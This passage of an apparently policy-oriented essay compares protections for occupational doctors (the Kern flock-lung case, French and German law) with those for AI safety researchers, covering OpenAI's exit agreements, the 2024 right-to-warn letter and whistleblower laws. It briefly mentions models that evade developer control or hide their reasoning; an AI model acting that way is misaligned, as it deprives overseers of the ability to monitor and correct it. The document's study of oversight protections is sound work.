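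The hospital offered Kern fairly generous terms. At the urging of Brown's then president, it offered to pay his salary for two years at any other health organisation that would continue the work, and to keep him for an extra year, until June 2000, if he didn't take a job elsewhere. Gee understood that another nearby university had offered him a full-time post and that he had accepted only part-time work there. Kern was much better off than most people who defy an employer, but the hospital was still ending the programme that had found the disease.

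Outside support did not save Kern's post. CAUT's president urged Canadian academics to write to Gee, and John Polanyi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was among those who did. Gee saw no "productive way" to reopen the case. The Navy nurse at Guantánamo also had eminent supporters, but the Navy had to follow a procedure to remove him, and his lawyer could use their letters in his defence. Memorial needed no such procedure because it could let Kern's contract run out.

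Nancy Olivieri had more success in Toronto at about the same time. Her hospital dismissed her after she warned patients, against the manufacturer's wishes, about the side effects of a drug she was testing. It took her back after sustained pressure from faculty groups and health experts.

### How the disease became accepted

The thoracic society responded strongly to the conference presentation, writing in its proceedings that "barriers to the open communication of scientific information must be resisted." Later in 1997 Kern's findings appeared in the weekly bulletin of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and a leading medical journal published the full paper in 1998. By May 1999 he had reported five more cases.

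NIOSH published its own report, *HETA 96–0093–2685 Microfibres, Inc*, in April 1998. Washko, Burkhart and Piacitelli concluded in it that flock dust was a health hazard at the factory. They reviewed Kern's eight cases and a ninth from 1985, and found that all nine people had worked in or near the areas where workers cut the flock or applied it to the fabric.

The investigators found small, irregular pieces of nylon in the air that people could inhale. Flock itself is visible to the naked eye, so a manager might reasonably have thought the fibres too large to reach deep into the lungs. Workers wore only disposable masks and used compressed air to blow settled flock off the machines, which filled the rooms with dust. In one flocking room the investigators measured 39.9 milligrams of fine dust per cubic metre. The legal limit was 5, but that limit was meant for fairly inert dusts and a normal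 working week. Many employees worked long overtime, and in early animal tests the factory's dust caused intense inflammation of the lungs. The report therefore advised that even the legal limit would not adequately protect the workers.

The investigators also surveyed 151 current employees. About a third of those who worked outside the offices had frequent chest symptoms such as coughing or breathlessness, and roughly half of these people found that their symptoms eased when they were away from work. None of the 143 usable chest X-rays showed the small shadows typical of dust disease. If Microfibres had relied on routine X-rays, as Johns-Manville did, it could truthfully have told most workers that their lungs looked normal.

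NIOSH's findings matter for the dispute because they came from people with no stake in Kern's career, although they relied partly on cases he had found. In *Flock Worker's Lung* (2000), Kern, Kuhn and colleagues then described a wider range of lung damage and narrowed the list of suspected causes. An editorial, *Occupational lung disease* (2013), treats the episode as a model for identifying new occupational causes of lung disease.

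The clearest benefit came at another company. CDC's *Workplace Medical Mystery Solved* describes a woman who worked at a greeting card factory, where flock gives some cards a fuzzy surface. Her doctor knew where she worked and suspected flock workers' lung. She told the factory's safety officer, who asked NIOSH to investigate. If Kern had obeyed the hospital, the doctor might have had no name for her illness.

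### The case for keeping the promise

There are good reasons to honour agreements like Kern's, though his defenders sometimes treat it as a trick. He needed the company's permission to enter the factory, and the agreement was one condition of getting it. If doctors break these agreements when they see fit, other companies may refuse to let them in, and the next disease will be harder to find. Kern's promise also covered his associates, so breaking it might expose them to a risk they had not chosen.

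Doctors can also be wrong. Kern's first two patients were reported to NIOSH as suspected cases of hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an allergic reaction in the lungs, but the full evidence later pointed to a different disease. A public warning after the second patient might have led people to look for mould, which can cause that reaction, instead of the real cause.

These are strong arguments against announcing a suspicion early, but they were weaker by the time Kern wanted to speak. He had eight cases, seven of them with biopsies, and he was taking them to a meeting of lung specialists, who were well placed to find a mistake. The worry about access is harder to dismiss, since Microfibres did stop cooperating with him. Still, it went on working with NIOSH and hired another doctor. Brown saw that as good faith, and perhaps it was. But hiring a doctor doesn't prove it, since Johns-Manville had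 doctors too, and a doctor whom the company can replace is a poor substitute for one who can publish.

### Whether a trade-secret clause can cover a danger

A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it. If competitors had learned that nylon dust was suspected of making people ill, they could have used the information mainly as a reason to clean up their own factories. Kern could describe the patients, the number of cases and the suspected cause without explaining how Microfibres got a better finish on its fabric. NIOSH's report describes the manufacturing process in some detail, and NIOSH sent it to the union and told the company to post it where employees could see it.

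A harder case would be one where the secret ingredient is the toxic chemical. LSU's *Trade Secrets*, part of a legal guide for doctors on a Louisiana State University website, says that competitors can sometimes copy a process just from knowing the name of a chemical. It says that occupational doctors must investigate the cause of toxic symptoms while respecting the employer's need for secrecy, and advises them to raise this problem before they take the work. Federal workplace safety rules partly resolve the conflict. According to the guide, they are meant partly to let doctors report dangerous exposures to the safety regulator without breaching trade secrets, and they cover doctors whom the company doesn't employ.

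That route would warn the regulator, but not doctors elsewhere who might see the same disease. Somebody has to publish to reach them, and a company can fairly ask only for time to remove real secrets. Some universities had already agreed to terms like these. The Los Angeles Times described a $25 million contract that gave the drug and seed company Novartis 30 days to check papers by Berkeley plant geneticists for its own secrets, and let it delay publication for up to 90 days if someone applied for a patent. The university kept the final decision on what to publish and when.

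Without such terms, a company can suppress a finding for years. Betty Dong, a pharmacologist in San Francisco, signed a nondisclosure agreement for a study of a thyroid drug that six million Americans took daily. Her results cast doubt on the drug's effectiveness and were not published until seven years later.

Microfibres apparently never carried out its threat to sue, so no court tested its reading of the clause. The company might well have lost, since American courts can refuse to enforce a contract that seriously harms the public. But the hospital acted on the threat. A hospital administrator who fears a lawsuit has little reason to find out whether the company would win, because a trial would be expensive even if the hospital won, and the hospital can avoid that expense by staying silent.

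### Pressure through a hospital and a university

Kern had much of what people recommend for safety staff. The company didn't pay his salary, Brown University had granted him academic freedom, and his contract had two years left. These protections helped him publish his findings within about three years of the first patient, whereas the asbestos companies had kept some of their findings out of print for decades. But the hospital received fees and donations from the company, so it was less independent than it looked. And because Kern worked for the hospital and taught at Brown, the university could support his right to publish while saying that his job was a matter for the hospital.

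Brown University promised in 1997 to write clearer rules for doctors in Kern's position. Its *Openness in Research Policy* now allows secrecy about research results only in rare cases, such as work in sensitive areas of technology where immediate publication would be inappropriate. This exception could matter a great deal for AI, because a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards might help a criminal, whereas nobody can use the news that nylon dust scars lungs to hurt anyone. That risk is a good reason to withhold the method for a while, but a much weaker reason to hide the fact that the safeguards fail.

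OpenAI's exit agreements and its 2026 dismissal of three safety researchers have since led to disputes over what its staff may disclose. Kern's experience is more relevant to outsiders, such as a university laboratory that tests a company's models and relies on the company for access or money. The laboratory's director may be more willing to resist the company than the university's lawyers are. The laboratory should settle how long the company may delay a paper, and who decides if they disagree, before it accepts access, while the company still wants something from it.

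## Company doctors protected by law in France and Germany

A French employer who wants to dismiss a company doctor must get permission from a government labour inspector. A German employer who wants to remove one from the post usually needs the consent of the works council, which the employees elect. These are among the strongest protections for employed doctors anywhere, and neither David Kern nor the doctors at Johns-Manville had anything like them. They make it hard to punish a doctor by dismissal or removal, but some French employers have targeted the doctor's licence instead.

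### The international standard

The principle behind both laws also appears in the International Labour Organization's *Convention (No. 161) concerning occupational health services* (1985), a treaty from the United Nations agency for labour standards. Article 10, which Global Health Rights reproduces, gives occupational health staff "full professional independence from employers, workers, and their representatives". Doctors need independence from workers too, because they may have to tell a man that he is fit for a job he wants to leave, just as they may have to tell a manager that the ventilation is inadequate. Article 10 leaves each government to decide who may dismiss the doctor.

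The International Commission on Occupational Health (ICOH), a scientific society, has had a code of ethics since 1992. Under its *International Code of Ethics for Occupational Health Professionals*, doctors and others in the field must have "full professional independence". They must ask for a "clause on ethics" in their employment contracts that covers their right to apply professional standards, and they must refuse terms that would limit their independence. The employer may learn whether a worker is fit for a job, and with what restrictions, but not the diagnosis. The worker is entitled to an explanation of the results.

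ICOH describes the code as the most used ethical tool in occupational safety and health. The code's weakness is that the doctor has to ask for the contract clause while being hired, when the company can choose someone else. French and German law avoid this problem by giving the doctor rights that don't depend on the contract.

### Permission to dismiss in France

Before dismissing a company doctor, a French employer must ask the elected staff committee for its opinion under *Article L4623-4 of the French Labour Code* (French Business Law). If the doctor works for a health service shared by several companies, the service's own supervisory committee or board considers the proposal.

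The committee can object to the dismissal but can't veto it. The labour inspector decides after hearing from a medical inspector, who is a government doctor. An employer who alleges serious misconduct can suspend the doctor immediately, but the suspension lapses if the inspector refuses the dismissal, under *Article L4623-5 of the French Labour Code*. If the inspector approves the dismissal and a minister or a court later annuls that decision, the doctor has two months to ask for the old job or an equivalent one, under *Article L4623-6 of the French Labour Code*.

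A French employer has to persuade someone outside the company before it can dismiss a company doctor, whereas in most jobs an employee who thinks a dismissal was unfair has to challenge it afterwards, without a salary. The employer can still dismiss a doctor who is incompetent or never turns up, but it has to be able to justify its reason when a government doctor questions it.

Company doctors need information as well as job security, so French law gives them free access to workplaces. They can also take samples and measurements, or have a laboratory take them, and the employer pays, according to Prévention BTP, a safety body for the construction industry. These powers make it hard for an employer to keep dust counts secret from the doctor. If the employer disputes the need for a test, the labour inspector decides.

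In France, a company doctor who finds a risk to workers' health must propose measures against it in writing, with reasons. The employer has to consider them and, if it refuses, explain why in writing. According to French Business Law's *Article L4624-9*, both documents go to the staff committee and the labour inspector, and to the medical inspector or the prevention staff of the social security bodies. The doctor cannot overrule a refusal or stop a machine. But the warning and the refusal are in files that the employer doesn't control, so it will be hard for the employer to deny knowing about the risk if workers fall ill ten years later.

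The doctor has more direct power over individual cases. If a job is damaging someone's health and nothing else will help, the doctor can declare that person unfit for it. The employer must then look for another post for them, and in practice usually dismisses them, saying that it has none. In *Inaptitudes*, a parliamentary question of December 2023, the left-wing member of parliament François Ruffin put the number of such findings at 100,000 a year and complained that the labour ministry did not even count them. Employers can lose money and staff because of these findings, so they are a common source of conflict.

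### The works council's consent in Germany

Germany's rules come from a 1973 Act, reproduced in Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz über Betriebsärzte, Sicherheitsingenieure und andere Fachkräfte für Arbeitssicherheit* (2013). Nobody may instruct company doctors on how to apply their medical expertise, and employers may not put them at a disadvantage for doing their job. Doctors answer only to their conscience in medical matters. They report directly to the head of the site, so their findings don't pass through a production manager who might soften them.

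If the doctor proposes a measure and the head of the site disagrees, the doctor can take it to the employer or, in a company, to the responsible member of the board. A board member who also refuses must give written reasons, and the works council gets a copy. The doctor must also tell the works council about the proposal. In firms with more than twenty employees, the doctor sits on a safety committee that meets at least once a quarter and includes the employer and two works council members.

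The employer needs the works council's consent to appoint an employed company doctor, to remove one, or to expand or restrict the doctor's duties. Requiring consent for changes to duties prevents the employer from keeping a doctor it dislikes in post with nothing to do. If the two sides can't agree, the Act refers them to the conciliation procedure that German law provides for other disputes between management and works councils.

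The French inspector is a state official, while the German works council is made up of the doctor's own colleagues. They know the doctor and would suffer if the doctor kept quiet about a hazard. But the council also bargains with management over other things, and it might give up an unpopular doctor in return for something it wanted more. Some of the employees who elect it may resent a doctor who recommends closing the paint shop where they work.

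The protection has other gaps. An employer that uses a freelance doctor or an outside service must hear the works council's views but does not need its consent. Fines for breaking the Act are small and indirect. The labour inspectorate must first issue an order, and an employer who defies it can be fined up to €25,000. In small firms the doctor may rarely be there. Under guidance from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, a business with up to twenty employees needs help with its risk assessment every one, three or five years, depending on the type of business.

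The Act matters a great deal for AI companies because it gives safety engineers and technicians the same freedom from instructions, access to the board and protection against removal as doctors, although most of them have no medical licence or patients. Their duties include checking equipment before anyone uses it and new working methods before the company introduces them. German law therefore treats independence as a requirement of the job, whether or not the person belongs to a profession with an oath.

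### Company doctors in the United States

American employers can dismiss most employees without giving a reason, and no general rule exempts company doctors. The sociologist Elaine Draper described the result in *The Company Doctor* (2003), drawing on more than a hundred interviews with company doctors, scientists, and government and union officials. The doctors she interviewed often spoke with anguish about trying to look after patients while management watched them, although medical journals, speeches and codes of ethics presented company doctors as independent.

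Interviews like these can't show how much of the strain came from weak job protection. A French doctor with an unsympathetic employer might say much the same, and giving people bad news is unpleasant even in a secure job. The interviews do show that doctors can be licensed, bound by a code and well aware of their duties, and still feel that the company is watching them.

### Employers' complaints to the French medical order

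Doctors practising in France must normally belong to the medical order, which can warn, suspend or strike off its members. A company doctor's legal protection against dismissal does not affect the order's decisions. In the best-known case, the company that complained to the order did not employ the doctor.

Dominique Huez was the company doctor at the Chinon nuclear power station from 1983 to 2013. In December 2011 he wrote a certificate for an employee of Orys, a subcontractor. The certificate linked the man's anxiety and depression to his experience of mistreatment at work, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Salarié stressé, médecin du travail sanctionné*. The employee used the certificate in the labour court and won his case. Orys complained to the medical order that Huez had relied on the man's word alone.

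The order called Huez to a conciliation meeting with the company. He stayed away because he would have had to explain his medical practice in front of his patient's employer, according to *Face aux pressions des employeurs, la profession défend son indépendance* in Le Quotidien du Médecin. The local branch then voted unanimously to join the complaint. Roger Terrazzoni, speaking for the branch, objected that Huez had talked to the press when he should have kept professional secrecy.

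Huez received a warning, the mildest penalty, in January 2014. He lost his appeal in September 2016 and had to pay Orys €1,000 towards its costs, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Poursuivi par un employeur et condamné à verser 1 000 euros*. He appealed again, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the penalty in June 2018. The court accepted that an employer may complain about a certificate that harms it directly, according to AP-HP's *Conseil d'Etat, 6 juin 2018, n° 405453* (2018). It also held that company doctors, like other doctors, may not write biased certificates or write certificates as a favour.

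The court reasonably objected that Huez, in his certificate, had taken sides over events at a site he did not know. An employer accused of mistreating someone deserves better evidence than that, even if the employee later wins in court. Still, more than four years passed between the warning and the final ruling, and another doctor watching the case might well write "anxiety" and leave out the cause.

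Ruffin listed several similar cases. Bernadette Berneron was penalised over a certificate that expressed concern about "managerial mistreatment". Karine Djemil received a six-month ban for linking two patients' severe depression to sexual and psychological harassment at work. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Je ne me laisserai pas faire* describes her appeal hearing, where her lawyer complained that the president of the lower chamber had asked for a psychiatric assessment of Djemil. One of the employers had accused her of launching a "crusade".

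Jean-Louis Zylberberg, company doctor to a firm near Paris that makes armoured doors, received the heaviest penalty. Between 2020 and 2022 he declared twelve of its employees unfit for their jobs. The employer could have challenged each finding in the labour court, which can ask a medical inspector to investigate. Instead, it complained to the medical order, alleging that he had issued the findings as favours. In January 2024 the regional disciplinary chamber banned him from practising for a year, with six months suspended, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un coup de massue* (2024).

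Twelve findings of unfitness are a lot for a small firm, and could mean either that the workplace was making people ill or that Zylberberg signed too readily. The labour court was the better place to find out which. He could not easily defend himself before the order because the evidence was his patients' medical histories. CGT's *Soutien à Jean-Louis Zylberberg* (2026), a statement from the union he belongs to, alleges that the panel twice asked him to break medical secrecy and gave his refusal as one reason for the penalty. The union was campaigning for him, so its account may leave out the chamber's other reasons. The order's national chamber scheduled his appeal for 20 January 2026.

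A 2007 decree made this problem worse. Before it, someone who complained about a doctor was only a witness. The decree made the complainant a party to the case, with access to the doctor's written defence. In *Question écrite n° 13243*, Delatte pointed out that an employer could use a complaint to learn about an employee's health. The doctor then has to choose between a weak defence and revealing the patient's health information.

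### How many doctors, and what they may write

Ruffin estimated, without giving a source, that employers file complaints against about a hundred practitioners a year. The French medical order's national council (Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins) says its national disciplinary chamber has judged very few cases against company doctors. Both could be true, because Ruffin's figure seems to include other doctors, and a case reaches the national chamber only if someone appeals. Neither figure measures how many doctors softened a certificate to avoid a complaint.

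The order's guidance on what company doctors may write is more sensible than its critics suggest. The order accepts that linking psychological illness to work is difficult, but warns doctors not to let that stop them from acting. Doctors meet their obligations if they base a finding on their own knowledge of the workplace, consultations with other employees and meetings with the employer. They should present what a patient told them as the patient's words. A company doctor with free access to the site can often meet this standard, though less easily when the patient works for a subcontractor elsewhere.

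Doctors' associations tried to stop employers from filing complaints against doctors by asking for a closed list of who may file them. The Conseil d'État refused in 2017, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les employeurs habilités à attaquer les médecins devant l'Ordre* reported. It has since given doctors some latitude in what they certify. A recycling company complained about a doctor's sick note, and the medical order gave her a warning, according to a legal opinion reproduced by Souffrance et Travail (2024), a website about suffering at work. In May 2024 the Conseil d'État ruled that a doctor who writes "burnout" on a sick note has not issued a biased certificate merely because she had no analysis of the patient's working conditions.

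The South African medical council took years to punish doctors who had deferred to the police. The French order has punished doctors who took the employees' side, though the two bodies are not equivalent, because the French order was enforcing a genuine rule about evidence. A licensing body's ability to protect independence depends partly on who can start a case and whether the professional can answer it without betraying a confidence. If AI safety researchers were licensed, their employers would probably file complaints against them too.

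### Fewer doctors and more delegated work

France also has too few company doctors. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Médecine du travail* reported in October 2026 that the shortage and new rules had turned these doctors from lone practitioners into coordinators of a growing team. Nurses and other staff now do work that doctors used to do.

French occupational health nurses have taken on some of the doctors' work without getting the same protection against dismissal. During the debate on the occupational health reform of August 2021, Dharréville, Brotherson and colleagues proposed in *Amendement n° 15* that employers should also need the labour inspector's permission to dismiss a nurse. A parliamentary inquiry into industrial diseases had recommended this in 2018, but the National Assembly rejected the amendment. An employer can therefore dismiss a nurse much more easily than a doctor, even though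 the nurse may be the first to notice that six people from one workshop have the same cough.

Since 2025, according to Entreprise et Santé, employees whose jobs require a driving authorisation or an electrical qualification have no longer needed a full fitness examination for that reason alone. The doctor certifies only that there is no medical objection to those tasks. This saves scarce time and may be a good trade, but doctors with excellent legal protection now see some workers less often.

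AI companies could easily make the same mistake with a rule that protected only the head of safety. The people who run the tests and first see a bad result would still depend on their managers' goodwill, so they would tell the head of safety only what they felt able to pass on.

### An AI safety lead under the German rule

As it stands, the German Act protects a company's own workers, so it would not cover the dangers of an AI model. But suppose a legislature copied it for safety leads at AI companies, and one lead wanted to delay a release by four weeks because a test for cyberattack skills gave a worrying result.

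She would have some protection before the dispute began. The company would have needed the works council's consent to appoint her, and could not have moved the cyberattack tests to another team without asking the council again. She would report to the chief executive rather than the head of research, and nobody could tell her how to interpret the result.

If the chief executive refused the delay, she could take the proposal to the responsible board member. A board member who also refused would have to give her written reasons and send the works council a copy. If the reason was that a competitor planned to release a similar model that week, the board member would have to state that in writing or find a better reason. The company could still release the model on schedule, but it could not remove her for objecting unless the works council agreed or the conciliation procedure ended in the company's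 favor.

Most of this would be easy for an AI company to adopt. A direct reporting line costs almost nothing, and a board member required to answer a safety lead in writing would need perhaps an hour to do it. The company could also promise in a contract not to give her instructions about her findings. A fine of €25,000 would hardly matter to a company worth hundreds of billions, but a legislature could raise it.

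The works council is the part of this system with no counterpart in American law, and a company can usually change a committee that it set up itself. Creating a works council would not fully solve the problem. In a German factory, the workers who elect the council also breathe the dust, so they have a strong reason to protect a doctor who complains about it. At an AI company, employees may own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed, while most of the people at risk work elsewhere and have no vote. The French labour inspector is a better model because he doesn't depend on the employees, but a government would need inspectors who understand the tests well enough to tell whether a safety lead is doing the job badly or is just inconvenient to the company.

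## OpenAI's exit agreements and the laws on reporting danger

In 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers had no works council or labour inspector to protect them. The company controlled the computing power they needed for their work, and its exit agreements let it penalise them for speaking after they left. OpenAI dropped the harshest terms within days of a news report that May. Legislators have acted more slowly, and the protections they have written since mostly cover reports to governments, not warnings to the public.

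### The computing promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means processing capacity on specialised chips, and a team without enough of it can't run experiments on large models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a researcher there.

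*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never got close to a fifth and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent.

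It is hard to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If it meant the second, even the New Yorker's figure might have been on schedule. But OpenAI closed the team after ten months, long before the fourth year.

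Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the problems went back to the beginning, which would suggest that ordinary competition for chips was more to blame than the boardroom fight.

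Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they wanted more emphasis on testing the models under development. That is a defensible view of safety research, but it doesn't explain why the company had promised the chips.

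The pressure on the team came before it had results, because a company that doesn't provide the chips for an experiment never has to decide whether to publish the findings. Nobody seems to have asked the team to falsify a result. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that publishing was also getting harder because the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over it. By his count, about 16 of some 30 people working on the long-term risks of very capable AI remained by August 2024.

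### How the exit agreements worked

Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement the week Leike resigned. Piper wrote that the agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for life, in a passage reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. A second Vox report, excerpted in AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), added that people had to sign relatively quickly.

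Companies often offer departing staff severance pay in return for a promise not to criticise the company, and someone who refuses gives up that extra money. OpenAI was instead threatening to take back pay that people had already earned, which a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called "egregious and unusual". OpenAI's agreement was also broader than the one David Kern signed at the textile factory, because a former employee could breach it by expressing a critical opinion, while the stated purpose of Kern's was to protect trade secrets.

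The secrecy clause made the ban on criticism much more effective. If a journalist had asked ten former safety researchers about OpenAI and all ten had declined to comment, she could not have known whether they were content or had signed the agreement, and the company's reputation would have benefited either way.

Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in April 2024 because, he said, he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very capable AI responsibly. His equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He could keep it if he signed the exit agreement, but then he could never publicly explain why he had left. He refused to sign so that he could speak freely, though he stood to lose all of the equity.

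Most people would find it hard to do the same. Suppose a researcher thinks a public warning has a one in a hundred chance of changing what the company does. She would give up $2 million for that chance, and most of the benefit would go to strangers. A colleague who signs may be just as worried but think that one more critical post won't help.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but it may not have needed to. Some of the people who told Kahn about the missing chips insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their equity. So the agreements discouraged people from saying openly that OpenAI had failed to keep a promise about safety.

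### The reversal, and Anthropic's severance agreements

After Vox's first report, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said the company was already correcting its exit paperwork. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

Altman's claim not to have known is disputed. Vox published a document from April 2023 with his signature, and Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed papers that let the company threaten people's equity. In an April 2025 court filing reported by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had since moved to its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew. Altman could have signed the document without reading every clause, so his signature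 doesn't prove he knew about the terms, but it does make him responsible for them.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, and that some agreements had not made clear whether people could mention those terms. He said that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, had started removing them in June, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Its staff had therefore faced a smaller penalty for refusing to sign than OpenAI's staff had. But before that summer, outsiders would also have had trouble telling whether some former Anthropic employees were silent because they had no criticism or because they had signed an agreement.

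### The open letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
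- Staff should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Current and former staff should be free to raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would have to judge when the other routes had failed. An employee who was wrong about the danger might publish something useful to a competitor or a criminal. But a company that rejected the demand could keep a concern secret by never resolving it.

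Critics said the letter offered few details. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found one specific complaint in Kokotajlo's accompanying interview with the New York Times: some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer conceded that the signatories' agreements might have stopped them from saying more, and OpenAI's promise to drop the ban on criticism did not allow them to reveal confidential information.

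The signatories were asking for a safe way to report problems, so they did not strictly need to prove a particular problem existed. But readers could not tell whether the signatories knew of a hidden danger or just thought the company was moving too fast. A claim that someone skipped a required test would have been much easier to check, but it is also the kind of claim a confidentiality agreement is most likely to cover. OpenAI replied that it supported rigorous debate, and it also set up a hotline for anonymous concerns.

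### The law in late 2026

American whistleblower laws gave the signatories little help. Most of these laws protect private-sector employees only when they report illegal conduct, and training a dangerous AI model was mostly legal. California and the European Union have since passed laws that go further, while a federal bill is still a proposal.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Whistleblowing Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) |
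|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; any employee who reports a breach of the law | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants, shareholders and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
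| Where they may report it | State attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a responsible colleague who can investigate | The company or public authorities; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, Congress, or people in the company who can act |

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property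 damage.

This definition is hard for an employee to apply. A researcher who finds that a model sometimes hides its reasoning may have no idea whether this could cause forty deaths, four thousand or none. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that New York's law protects people who report significant harm to even one person. It also notes that California's definition excludes a cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out, however large.

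This protection applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety staff probably qualify, but an engineer on a product team who finds the same problem may not. Contractors don't qualify, although AI companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to the bill before it passed. The law also applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 the institute could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI.

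All employees of those companies also have a simpler and possibly more useful right to report breaches of the law to a government agency. California already protected anyone who did so, and SB 53 makes more kinds of conduct illegal. It bars large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. If a developer claimed in its safety report that a model had passed a test it had failed, an employee could tell the attorney general without having to estimate how many people might die. The company could still reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

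SB 53 also makes it easier to sue over retaliation. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden matters because the employer usually has another explanation. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her concerns played no part. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

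A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff into silence. This is slightly closer to the French system, in which an employer needs permission before dismissing a company doctor, but the California employee still has to go to court. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for some other breaches of SB 53, so deterrence has to come mainly from the threat of damages in a lawsuit.

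Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The employee gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them personally. The institute warns that a company could often work out who sent a report, since few people may know about a particular test. Reports that staff send to the attorney general instead are exempt from public records requests, so the public may not hear about them. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary.

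### The European rules

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's existing 2019 Whistleblowing Directive to breaches of the Act. The protection was due to start on 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers gives the example of an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate cybersecurity. She needs only a reasonable belief that the information is true. If she is treated badly after reporting it, the employer has to show that the report was not the reason.

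The directive covers more people than SB 53. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation, which could matter to couples who both work in AI. But it doesn't cover every danger, because the person must be reporting a suspected breach of EU law. Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether that includes risks from a model that a company uses only internally. EU countries have written the directive into their own laws unevenly, so the protection may vary by country.

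Staff can report to the company, a public authority, or both at once. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to an AI provider anonymously send documents to the AI Office and answer its questions. The office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it has promised to say within fourteen working days whether it can handle a case, and normally to report back within three months.

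The directive is the only one of the three measures that gives some protection to people who go public. It protects them if they have reported the breach and nobody has dealt with it properly in time, if the public faces imminent danger, or if they have good reason to expect retaliation or collusion from the authorities. This is fairly close to the last demand in the 2024 letter. However, the protection applies only if EU law governs the person's working relationship with the company. A researcher in San Francisco with a Californian contract could probably send the AI Office a report, but the directive would not protect her job.

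### The federal bill

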